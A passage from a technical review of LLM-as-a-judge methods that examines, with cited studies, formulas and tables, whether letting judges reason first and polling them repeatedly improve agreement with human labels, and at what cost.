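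Verma and colleagues ran one judge, QwQ-32B, with thinking on and off. Their 24 comparisons covered plans from four models at three levels of difficulty, judged with and without the reference plan. Thinking never changed agreement by more than 0.3 percentage points. On average, it raised agreement by 0.11 points when the judge saw the reference plan and lowered it very slightly when the judge did not.

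However, the judge still wrote explanations with thinking off. It had to give all four scores in one reply, with a one-sentence justification after each, so only the first score was a direct verdict. The fourth came after three scores and three justifications, any of which could have influenced it.

QwQ-32B may also have kept reasoning in the runs meant to have thinking off. It was released as a model that always reasons, and the setting that Verma and colleagues list for it, "enable_thinking", is the switch for the later Qwen3 models. If they used that setting, it may have had no effect on QwQ-32B, which would explain why the results with thinking on and off are so close. Changing the temperature of another judge, Qwen3-32B, moved agreement by up to 0.6 points, twice the largest difference between thinking on and off.

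Even if the switch worked, better reasoning would not always have improved the judge's score. In one example, a user asks whether a purchase looks abnormal, and the plan runs two checks in the opposite order from the reference plan. QwQ-32B gave full marks for the order because neither check depends on the other. The program, which compares the calls position by position, gave 0.33. Such cases seem to be a minority, since the program matched a human annotator on 92.7 per cent of scores in a sample of 120 hard items. The prompt also tells the judge to give full marks unless it sees a clear violation, which leaves less room for reasoning to change the marks it gives.

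### More effort when the judge has the answer key

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested how much the amount of reasoning matters. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects. Ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then judged each answer correct or incorrect. Each model used three prompts, each at low and medium effort, for 60 judge designs in all.

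The designs were right 96.5 per cent of the time on average, and even the worst reached 92.7 per cent. Lower effort made almost no difference:

| Items | Accuracy, medium effort | Accuracy, low effort | Verdicts that changed with effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 96.5% | 96.4% | 2.0% |
| 124 on which at least 90% of designs agreed, but not all | 96.8% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| 47 ambiguous items | 64.2% | 64.5% | 13.5% |

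The task needed much less reasoning than the difficulty of the questions suggests. Every judge received the verified correct answer, so it mostly had to decide whether two answers matched. That can take some reasoning, for instance when the answers are two forms of the same equation, but it is far easier than solving the problem.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's labelling method also hides differences. They took the majority verdict as the correct label when at least 90 per cent of the designs agreed, which settled 553 of the 600 items. All the designs agreed on 429 of these, so every judge is 100 per cent accurate on them by definition, at either effort setting, and a mistake they all made counts as correct.

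The researchers resolved the other 47 items, the ambiguous ones in the table, by hand. A change of effort switched 13.5 per cent of the verdicts on these items, or about six items in a typical comparison. The switches went both ways, so accuracy stayed about the same, and some were probably ordinary variation between runs. Using a different model changed 36.5 per cent of verdicts on the same items.

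Some models also changed in ways the averages don't show. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy fell from 96.1 to 95.1 per cent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 96.1 to 96.7. Qwen 3.8 27B's accuracy stayed roughly the same, but the share of its errors that came from accepting wrong answers rose from 50 per cent at low effort to 78 per cent at medium effort, although each figure is based on only about 50 errors.

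The instructions affected the kind of mistake more than the effort setting did. The longest prompt had the judges follow a procedure that included checking whether the reasoning behind a matching answer was sound. Accuracy was 96.6 per cent with the shortest prompt and 96.0 per cent with the longest, but the share of errors that were too lenient fell from 81 per cent to 52 per cent. Someone who grades against an answer key can probably save money by choosing low effort. These results don't show whether the same judges could grade well without reasoning, or how much effort they would need without the key.

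### Models that reason when told not to

The doubt about QwQ-32B applies to other studies too. Lei and colleagues tested whether six models stop reasoning when thinking is turned off, or set to its lowest level if it can't be turned off. They had GPT-5.5 check any text that came with an answer for a reasoning step, and its labels matched human annotators' labels 98.8 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of replies that still contained visible reasoning.

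| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, plus an instruction to answer without any reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The questions were ordinary test questions rather than judging tasks. The first two rows are the most relevant, since most judges answer yes or no or choose between two responses. The apparently reassuring result in the first row comes from questions about general knowledge and short passages. When Lei and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions with numerical answers into the form "Proposed answer: 50. Is it correct?", Qwen3-32B still reasoned visibly in 37 per cent of replies with thinking off. A judge checking a mathematics answer does a very similar task.

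A comparison that relies only on turning thinking off could underestimate the benefit of reasoning where that benefit is largest. Suppose reasoning raises accuracy by 12 points, but the judge still reasons on 37 per cent of items when thinking is off. If those items are typical, the comparison will show a gain of only about 7.6 points. Researchers can guard against this by strictly instructing the judge to give only a verdict, then counting how many replies comply.

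The effect of suppressing the reasoning also depends on the method. The strict instruction barely changed accuracy on yes-or-no questions, but starting the reply with "The answer is" lowered it by about 9 points on average across the four models tested this way. Some of these replies left the answer blank or unfinished, so part of the drop may come from the format rather than the lack of reasoning.

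### Consistency with and without a rationale

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures repeatability instead of accuracy. Its test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and may declare a tie. The main measure is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models, gave conflicting verdicts on 7 per cent of pairs in an easy set, where the answers came from six models of very different ability, and on 25 per cent in a hard set, where all six answers came from the same model.

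Under SAGE's standard prompt, judges write a detailed explanation before the verdict. Feng and colleagues also tested a prompt for the verdict alone, and most judges became less consistent on the easy set. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B became 52 per cent worse, whereas a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved. For a judge that reasons in a hidden block, such as DeepSeek-R1, the verdict-only prompt removes only the visible explanation.

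The judge gpt-oss-120b also became more consistent as its reasoning effort was raised from low to high, although Feng and colleagues call the improvement minor. Having a judge write its own grading criteria once per question and reuse them for every pair reduced conflicting verdicts by 16 per cent. A judge that reasons afresh about each pair can apply different standards from one pair to the next, and more reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent that.

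None of this shows that reasoning made the verdicts more accurate, since a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent on SAGE. Feng and colleagues show that more consistent models tend to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across models between conflicting verdicts and errors on a labelled benchmark. But a new prompt could make a single model more consistent just by leading it to declare more ties.

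### Judges trained to reason

Several projects from 2025, including EvalPlanner, J1 and RM-R1, train models to reason specifically about judging. If such a judge beats the model it started from, the improvement could come from the reasoning it writes or from better standards it learned in training. To tell these apart, researchers would have to run the trained judge with and without its reasoning.

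Feng and colleagues compared one judge of this kind, JudgeLRM, with its starting models on SAGE's hard set. The 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM gave conflicting verdicts on 64 per cent of pairs, compared with 82 per cent for its starting model. For the 3-billion version, the rate rose from 69 to 76 per cent. The starting models probably also reasoned before giving a verdict, since the standard prompt asks for it, so these differences mostly reflect training.

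M-Prometheus, a judge trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model to give feedback and scores, did better overall, at 53 per cent. JudgeLRM did better on mathematics, with conflicts on 40 per cent of pairs, compared with 49 per cent for M-Prometheus. Most of JudgeLRM's improvement over its starting model came on mathematics and safety. Its conflict rate fell by only about a tenth on factual accuracy, following precise instructions and staying on topic.

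Training a judge for one kind of task may not help with another. Verma and colleagues tested Prometheus-2, an earlier judge that writes feedback before each score, on tool calls. Its agreement with the program was usually 20 to 30 points lower than the general-purpose judges'. Its age may be part of the reason, but reasoning before the score wasn't enough to make up the difference.

The opposite comparison, which holds training fixed, supports reasoning more clearly. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) ran Qwen3 models as judges with thinking on and off. Adding seven worked examples to the non-thinking judges' prompt raised accuracy by 4.5 points, less than half the gain from thinking, and needed 4.5 times as much computation as thinking did. Thinking also made the judge harder to sway with long-winded answers. Its verdicts stayed the same in 83 per cent of cases, compared with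 74 per cent without thinking.

### Calculations and impressions

The size of the gain depends heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen3 judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on *JudgeBench* and two other benchmarks. Each judge chose the better of two responses, once with thinking and once without. The gains relative to the extra computation were largest in mathematics and coding. Judgements about safety and factual knowledge improved little, and in some cases got worse.

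This fits the geometry example. Checking a calculation or tracing what a program does takes several steps, and writing down each result makes the next step easier. If the question is which city is a country's capital, a paragraph of reasoning won't supply a fact the judge lacks. Zhang and colleagues found that the two modes usually agreed on factual recall and short answers, so thinking mostly added cost.

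Judgements of overall quality fall somewhere in between. *Multi-Crit* compared judges with and without thinking, and found that thinking helped more on reasoning with checkable answers than on open-ended writing. A judge of tone or helpfulness has few intermediate results to write down, and reasoning may add little to its first impression. Reasoning could still help it keep to a list of criteria. In *Multi-Crit*, smaller models seemed to benefit in this way, while larger ones gained little and may have become more biased.

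The benefit of reasoning therefore depends on the size of the judge as well as the task. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, larger judges made fewer mistakes without reasoning first, so reasoning had fewer to correct. The largest model they tested has 8 billion parameters, so their figures may overstate how much today's strongest judges would gain on the same items. The gain could return on harder items, where even a strong judge may need to write out a long proof or trace a large program to determine whether the work is correct.

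## Polling the same judge several times

Unlike reasoning, which changes how a judge reaches each verdict, polling repeats the same call, so it can only remove errors that vary between calls. In studies that checked majority votes against human labels, three to five polls usually raised accuracy by zero to four percentage points. More polls rarely help and can lower accuracy.

### Random variation and stable lean

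Suppose human graders give an answer 6 out of 10, and a judge that scores it hundreds of times gives it 7.5 on average. The 1.5-point gap is the judge's stable lean on that answer. The individual scores also scatter around 7.5, and polling averages away this random variation. If the scatter has a standard deviation of one point and the calls are independent, the expected squared error of the mean of k scores is

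$$\text{lean}^2 + \frac{\text{random variance}}{k} = 1.5^2 + \frac{1^2}{k}$$

The expected squared error is 3.25 for a single score and 2.45 for the mean of five scores. Averaging more scores cannot reduce it below 2.25.

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, derives the same split for LLM judges in general and shows that a judge's bias does not shrink with more calls. A judge that overrates long answers will still overrate them after a hundred polls. Measuring the bias requires correct labels, and people use judges mainly to avoid collecting them. In Mouzouni's experiments, a judge called once per answer approved between 38 and 94 per cent of the incorrect answers. Polling would correct the approvals that were chance errors, but it would confirm any that the judge gives most of the time.

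The formula also assumes that each call is an independent draw. Calls can share errors if, for example, the provider's servers process them in the same batch. Mouzouni gives an approximate correction, in which ρ is the correlation between calls on one item:

$$k_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, five calls are worth about 2.8 independent ones.

### What a majority vote does to each item

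For yes-or-no verdicts, the lean on an item shows up in p, the probability that a single call gives the right verdict. An odd number k of independent polls has a correct majority with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

Majority voting makes the judge's more likely verdict on an item even more likely, whether that verdict is right or wrong. If the judge gets an item right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that five polls give exactly three correct verdicts is 0.309, four 0.360 and five 0.168, so the majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time. On an item that the judge gets right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of five polls is right 31.7 per cent of the time.

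A real test set contains both kinds of item. Suppose a judge has p = 0.9 on 80 per cent of items and p = 0.3 on the other 20 per cent:

| Polls | Accuracy where p = 0.9 | Accuracy where p = 0.3 | Accuracy on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 82.6% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 12.6% | 82.3% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 9.9% | 81.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

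After five polls, accuracy on the easier items can barely improve further, while accuracy on the harder items keeps falling, so overall accuracy starts to drop.

Two judges can both be 78 per cent accurate on a single poll and gain very different amounts from repeated polling. A judge with a 78 per cent chance of being right on each item would reach 92.6 per cent by majority vote over five polls. A judge that is always right on 78 per cent of items and always wrong on the rest would stay at 78 per cent however many times it was polled.

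Liu (2026) shows in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that two runs on a labelled set of items are enough to narrow down how repeated polling will affect accuracy. If a judge is right on an item with probability p, moving from one poll to a majority vote of three changes its accuracy on that item by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), and two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Three polls can therefore change overall accuracy by at most half the disagreement rate. In the mixed example, two runs disagree on 22.8 per cent of items, so the change can't exceed 11.4 points, and the actual gain is 4.1 points.

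Liu also shows that three polls are guaranteed to improve accuracy if items on which exactly one of the two runs is right are more than twice as common as items on which both are wrong. The mixed example just meets this condition, with 22.8 per cent against 10.6 per cent. Liu further shows that if software breaks ties at random, an even number of polls is exactly as accurate as the odd number below it, so raising k from three to four does not improve accuracy.

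### Averaging scores

When a judge gives scores, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts how repeatable the mean of k runs will be. If r is the correlation between two single runs across items, the correlation between two means of k runs is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The formula comes from educational testing, where it predicts how lengthening a test changes its reliability. It assumes that the added parts measure the same thing as the original test, with the same amount of error. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (2023) calls this assumption usually unrealistic, but repeated runs of one judge with one prompt fit it unusually well because every run draws from the same distribution.

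The formula also limits how much polling can improve the correlation with human scores. Write each run's score as a stable part T plus random noise that has nothing to do with the human score H. Averaging leaves the relationship between T and H unchanged and only reduces the noise, which gives

$$\text{corr}(\text{mean of } k,\, H) = \text{corr}(T, H)\,\sqrt{r_k}$$

Dividing this by the same expression for one run shows that the correlation with people grows by a factor of

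$$\sqrt{\frac{r_k}{r}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

With unlimited runs, the factor approaches 1/√r. The table applies it to two invented judges that both start with a correlation of 0.50 with human scores:

| Correlation between runs | With people, one run | With people, mean of five | With people, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

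The second judge gives nearly the same judgments in every run, so repeated polling can remove little noise. Almost all of its disagreement with people comes from T, the part that stays the same across runs.

Yagubyan reports a test in which two OpenAI models scored 58 answers 50 times each. The intraclass correlation, which serves as r here, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. By the formula, averaging five runs would raise these to 0.87 and 0.94, and the correlation with human scores could grow by about 23 and 10 per cent. The gains would probably be smaller on a more varied set of answers. Nearly all of Yagubyan's answers were good, averaging more than 9 out of 10, so even a little noise was large compared with the real differences between them.

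### Rating Roulette

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured how often judges contradict themselves and the effect of voting across repeated runs. They ran three open-weight models three times each, with the same prompt and settings. In the main task, the judge decided whether each of about 5,200 human-labeled news summaries in the SummaC collection was consistent with its article. The accuracies below are balanced accuracies.

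| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha across runs | One run, average | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

None of the judges reached an alpha of 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. They were even less consistent when comparing chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, where alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. The most consistent judge, Qwen3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61 per cent of MT-Bench items.

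The majority vote beat the average single run for every judge, by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Llama was by far the least consistent, yet it gained slightly less than DeepSeek. Judging by its alpha, two runs disagreed on up to a third of the summaries, so Liu's limit would have allowed a change of roughly 17 points. It gained only 2.3, probably because the wrong verdict was about as likely as the right one on many of the summaries where its verdict varied, and voting helps little in such cases.

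Turning sampling off made each judge repeatable but lowered its accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with its average single run with sampling. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that repeatability trades off against accuracy. The evidence for a loss is weak, since none of these drops exceeds the standard deviation between runs of the same judge with sampling. The evidence is clearer that voting is more accurate than a single run without sampling, since the majority of three runs scored 1.4 to 3 points higher.

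When a judge gives its verdict directly, a majority vote at temperature 1 converges on the greedy verdict as the number of polls grows. In the mixed example above, a greedy judge would score 80 per cent, the same as a majority vote with unlimited polls. The two can differ if the judge reasons first, because greedy decoding follows a single rationale, which may not lead to the judge's most common verdict.

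Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call the result of such settings "fixed randomness". A fixed random seed makes the output repeatable, but the output is still one random draw, and another seed might have given a different one. They had three judges pick the best of five responses 100 times, changing only the seed. Agreement among the judges ranged from 0.17 to 1, although half of the runs fell between 0.40 and 0.47.

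### The Coin Flip Judge

Yagubyan had judges compare each of 29 response pairs 50 times and found a flip rate of about 14 per cent, but the rate varied widely between questions. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict on 10. Each judge also had 8 questions on which more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from its most common one. The highest flip rate was 56 per cent, on a reasoning question where the judge's most common verdict appeared in only 44 per cent of runs. A rate above 50 per cent was possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

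Yagubyan then estimated how many polls it takes to match the majority verdict of all 50 runs. A single poll matched it 86.6 per cent of the time. Three polls were enough for 90 per cent agreement, and 11 for 95 per cent. For the 15 less stable questions, 90 per cent agreement took 15 polls, and even 50 polls were not enough for 95 per cent.

These figures measure only repeatability, because Yagubyan compared the verdicts with the judge's own majority verdict, not with human labels. Yagubyan nonetheless describes the minority verdicts as "incorrect" and recommends 10 polls as a minimum standard. The data support 10 polls for getting a stable verdict on closely matched responses, but they don't show that the tenth poll makes the verdict more accurate.

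In a further test at temperature 0, with 10 runs per question, the flip rate fell from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 questions, and its verdicts split evenly on one of them. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching on the servers. Position bias may better explain some of them. If this test also shuffled the order of the responses between runs, a judge that always prefers the first response would flip about half the time, even with no randomness in the model.

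### Gains with three, five, seven and nine votes

The most detailed test against human labels comes from Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Their judges read either a long research report or the full record of an AI agent's coding session, then decide whether it meets one specific requirement. Six judges voted up to nine times at temperature 1 on a fifth of the benchmark. On the research reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points with any number of votes. The gains on coding sessions were larger and more varied, as the table shows in points of balanced accuracy relative to one vote:

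| Votes | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3.3 | +2.3 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 5 | +4.3 | +3.0 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 7 | +4.5 | +3.0 | +2.1 | +2.1 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| 9 | +4.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.8 | +0.6 | −3.6 |

Three votes produced most of the average gain, and nine were no better on average than three. Peng and colleagues recommend starting with three to five votes.

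GPT-OSS-120B behaved much like the invented judge with the mixed items. Peng and colleagues found that it was usually right on 80.2 per cent of the coding requirements and usually wrong on the other 19.8 per cent. On the requirements it usually got wrong, a single vote was right 10.5 per cent of the time, while a majority of five votes was right only 4.4 per cent of the time.

That pattern can't account for the whole 3.6-point fall. Even if voting removed every lucky correct verdict from the second group, plain accuracy would drop by only 2.1 points (10.5 per cent of 19.8 per cent). The benchmark's score, however, gives equal weight to four categories of requirement, and to passes and failures within each category. The coding test had only about 170 items, with about 18 in the smallest category. If five of those 18 were failures, changing the verdict on one of them would move the overall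 score by 2.5 points. The direction of the decline is real, but its size may depend on a handful of items.

Liu tested smaller models on two yes-or-no tasks that resemble judging, deciding whether two questions are duplicates and whether a sentence answers a question. At a temperature of 0.2, two runs of Qwen2.5-7B disagreed on only about 0.6 per cent of the items in the sentence task, so taking three or five votes could not have raised accuracy by even half a point. For Llama 3.1 8B on the duplicate questions, five votes lowered accuracy by 0.06 points at a temperature of 0.2 and raised it by 2.57 points at a temperature of 2. The higher temperature also made a single call less accurate, so part of the gain from voting only made up for that loss. A large gain from voting is therefore not a reason to raise the temperature.

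Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on many questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models answer 198 graduate-level science questions and compared one attempt with a vote over 64. Average accuracy rose from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Yet voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 66 per cent for Llama. These models were answering questions, not judging, and they were usually wrong. A competent judge would have far fewer items on which voting lowers accuracy, but those may be the items where a reliable verdict matters most.

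### The cost of polls and when to stop

Without discounts for repeated text, k polls cost k times as much as one. The coding sessions in Peng and colleagues' benchmark average about 49,000 tokens, so taking five votes on a single requirement means processing nearly 250,000 input tokens. Checking several requirements in one call would save money for extra votes, but it reduces accuracy. With four or five requirements per call, every judge Peng and colleagues tested lost accuracy on coding sessions, often by more than 10 points.

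A safer way to save calls is to stop polling once the outcome can't change. In a five-vote majority, that happens when three verdicts match. For the invented judge with the mixed items, stopping there takes an average of 3.4 calls per item instead of 5 and returns the same verdicts. It is slower, though, because at least some calls have to wait for earlier ones to finish.

More elaborate methods make fewer calls on stable items and more on unstable ones. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) does this for scores to limit the largest error on any single item. If one answer's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and another's have 0.5, the first needs 16 times as many calls to reach the same precision.

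Adaptive polling can save many calls when the starting call budget is large. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimated how many of 100 responses a judge would reliably give the top score. Choosing each item to poll based on the results so far matched the accuracy of polling all items equally, with 81 to 88 per cent fewer calls. The study simulated the calls from each judge's known score probabilities. Because the target was the judge's own behaviour, the result concerns repeatability, not agreement with people. With a poorly fitting statistical model, the 90 per cent intervals contained the true value only 13 to 23 per cent of the time.

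Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, reports similar savings from software developed at the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when the estimated score is precise enough. In nine trials with about 200 items and 10 attempts at each, the software cut 57 to 97 per cent of the attempts and changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pilditch was repeating the system under test, not a judge, and there is much less to cut when a judge is polled only three times.

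Mouzouni required a formal guarantee and found less benefit from stopping early. A rule that checks the votes after every call and keeps the risk of misidentifying the judge's most common answer to at most 5 per cent can't stop before the 53rd call, so it saves no calls at ordinary budgets. Looser rules stop sooner because they allow a higher risk of error, and none of them protects against a consistent bias in the judge. In Bahuguna's test, stopping when at least three-quarters of the first eight answers agreed cut the number of samples by about a third and barely changed accuracy. But even where Qwen's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5 per cent of the time.

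### More polls or more test items

Extra polls are a poor substitute for extra test items when the aim is to compare systems. A benchmark score is uncertain partly because the judge's verdicts vary and partly because another set of items would have given another score. With n randomly chosen items and k polls on each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{calls}}}{k}\right)$$

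Here σ²_items is the variance between items and σ²_calls is the variance between calls on the same item. Adding items reduces both terms, but polling each item more times reduces only the second. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) proves a more general version of this result for experiments that also vary the prompt and the order of the responses.

Suppose a system passes about 72 per cent of items, with a variance of 0.16 between items and 0.04 between repeated calls on the same item. Two runs of the judge would disagree on 8 per cent of items. With a budget of 1,000 calls, judging 1,000 items once gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Judging 200 items five times gives 2.9 points, and even unlimited polls on those 200 items would only reduce the standard error to 2.8.

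If two systems answer the same items, the variance that matters is the variance of the difference between their scores. This is often smaller, because items that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, so judge noise makes up a larger share of it. By the formula, new items are still a better use of the budget than extra polls, as long as they cost no more.

Noise can also affect a comparison between two systems less than the number of flipped verdicts suggests. Yagubyan warns that a 100-question benchmark would contain about 14 flips, or verdicts that go against the judge's majority, which is enough to reverse close rankings. But those 14 would not all favour the same system, and if the flips are independent, they give the number of wins a standard deviation of at most 3.4. For two evenly matched systems, a single verdict on each of 100 randomly chosen questions gives a total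 standard deviation of 5, so the choice of questions adds at least as much uncertainty as the flips do.

Measurements on a real benchmark support this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored without a judge, and found that differences between items accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance in scores. As the budget grew, the best use of it was to add items until none were left.

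Extra polls make more sense once every available item is in use. If the goal is the score on exactly those items, the choice of items adds no uncertainty, so only the variation between calls remains. Extra polls can also be cheaper than new items when each new item needs a human label, as in a test of the judge itself. Peng and colleagues estimate that labelling their 2,458 items took about 500 hours of skilled work, worth roughly $24,500, or about $10 per item.

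Polling the judge more times or adding more test items will not correct a bias that favours one system. If a judge overrates long answers and one chatbot writes longer answers than the other, a bigger test will only measure that unfair advantage more precisely.

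## Reasoning and polling together

ChainPoll's test did not include the versions of the judge needed to separate the effect of reasoning from that of polling. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) tested all four combinations, with and without each technique. Nearly all of the gain came from polling when the judge had a detailed rubric, and most of it came from reasoning when the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer. The gain from using both was smaller than the sum of their separate gains, apparently because reasoning and polling remove some of the same random variation.

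### Four versions of one judge

The main judge was GPT-4o, which scored answers from 1 to 5 on BIGGEN-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks in areas such as instruction following, tool use and reasoning. The full prompt contained a reference answer worth a 5 and a hand-written rubric describing each score. The chain-of-thought judge wrote feedback and then a score. For the direct judge, Yamauchi and colleagues ended the prompt with the marker that comes just before the score, so the judge wrote the score first. They compared one greedy call with the mean of five calls at temperature 1. The table gives the correlation with human scores.

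| Prompt includes | Greedy, direct | Greedy, CoT | Mean of five, direct | Mean of five, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference answer | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Rubric only | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.507 | 0.571 | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.378 | 0.466 | 0.422 | 0.487 |

With the full prompt, averaging five polls raised the correlation by about 0.03 whether or not the judge reasoned first, and reasoning changed it by at most 0.002. With neither aid, reasoning and polling together added 0.109. Reasoning accounts for 0.088 of that gain if it is added before polling and 0.065 if it is added after, or roughly 60 to 80 per cent. With only a reference answer, reasoning and polling each added about 0.06 alone, but only 0.084 together.

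Adding a rubric raised the greedy direct judge from 0.378 to 0.612, more than twice the gain from reasoning and polling together without a rubric. A rubric describes what a good answer to the task looks like. Without one, the judge has to work this out itself, and writing feedback probably helps with that.

The study reports no error bars, so differences of a few thousandths are not good evidence of a real effect. To remove the rubric, Yamauchi and colleagues switched to the MT-Bench prompt, which asks for a short explanation instead of detailed feedback, so the upper and lower halves of the table differ in wording as well as in the rubric. The direct prompts still asked for feedback, which Chiang and Lee found can improve ratings, so the table may understate the benefit of reasoning over a prompt that asks only for a score.

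### Why the gains overlap

Yamauchi and colleagues also measured how closely the five scores matched. The next table gives Krippendorff's alpha for GPT-4o on BIGGEN-Bench and on EvalBiasBench, which mixes correct answers with answers designed to exploit judges' biases.

| Prompt includes | BIGGEN-Bench, direct | BIGGEN-Bench, CoT | EvalBiasBench, direct | EvalBiasBench, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
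| Rubric and reference answer | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.855 | 0.865 |
| Rubric only | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Reference answer only | 0.818 | 0.909 | 0.856 | 0.839 |
| Neither | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.650 | 0.811 |

On BIGGEN-Bench, removing the rubric made direct scores less repeatable, while scores given after reasoning stayed almost as repeatable as before. Polling helped most when the judge scored directly without the rubric, adding 0.063 and 0.044 to its correlation. When the judge reasoned first, also without the rubric, polling added only about 0.02 because reasoning had left less noise for averaging to remove.

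Repeatable scores were not necessarily more accurate. With reasoning, GPT-4o had almost the same alpha with only the reference answer (0.909) as with the full prompt (0.908), but its correlation with human scores was lower with only the reference answer (0.591 versus 0.666).

The Spearman–Brown formula gives rough predictions from these alphas. An alpha of 0.908 for single runs implies a repeatability of 0.980 for the mean of five, so the correlation with human judgments should grow by a factor of √(0.980/0.908), or 1.039. The table compares such predictions with Yamauchi and colleagues' results, including those for a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B.

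| Judge | Prompt | Alpha | Greedy | Mean of five, predicted | Mean of five, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, CoT | Full | 0.908 | 0.635 | 0.660 | 0.666 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, CoT | Full | 0.806 | 0.593 | 0.645 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4o, direct | Neither aid | 0.833 | 0.378 | 0.406 | 0.422 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, CoT | Neither aid | 0.758 | 0.273 | 0.304 | 0.346 |

The predictions are close for the full prompt and too low for the bare one. They use alpha to approximate the correlation between runs, which is reasonable for repeated runs of one judge. They also use a greedy call to approximate a single call at temperature 1, which the study does not report. If greedy scores agree less well with people than single sampled scores do on average, the predictions start from too low a value, which may explain why they are too low for the bare prompt.

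More than five polls would add little. By the same formula, unlimited polls with the full prompt would raise GPT-4o's correlation from 0.666 to about 0.673 and Llama's from 0.641 to about 0.656.

### Averaging scores instead of voting

The gain from polling depended heavily on how Yamauchi and colleagues combined the five scores. With the full prompt and reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.635 for a greedy call, 0.647 for the majority score, 0.648 for the median and 0.666 for the mean. The majority score therefore improved on the greedy call by less than half as much as the mean did. The mean did best in all 12 combinations of judge, prompt and reasoning. In one of them, Llama without the rubric, the majority score did slightly worse than a single greedy call.

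Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the advantage to fine distinctions such as a score of 4.5, since the majority or median of five whole-number scores can only be a whole number, such as 4 or 5.

For yes-or-no verdicts, ChainPoll reports the share that are yes, which is the counterpart of the mean. This share is more useful than a majority vote for ranking answers by risk, but a cut-off at one half turns it back into a majority vote.

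### Using the probabilities directly

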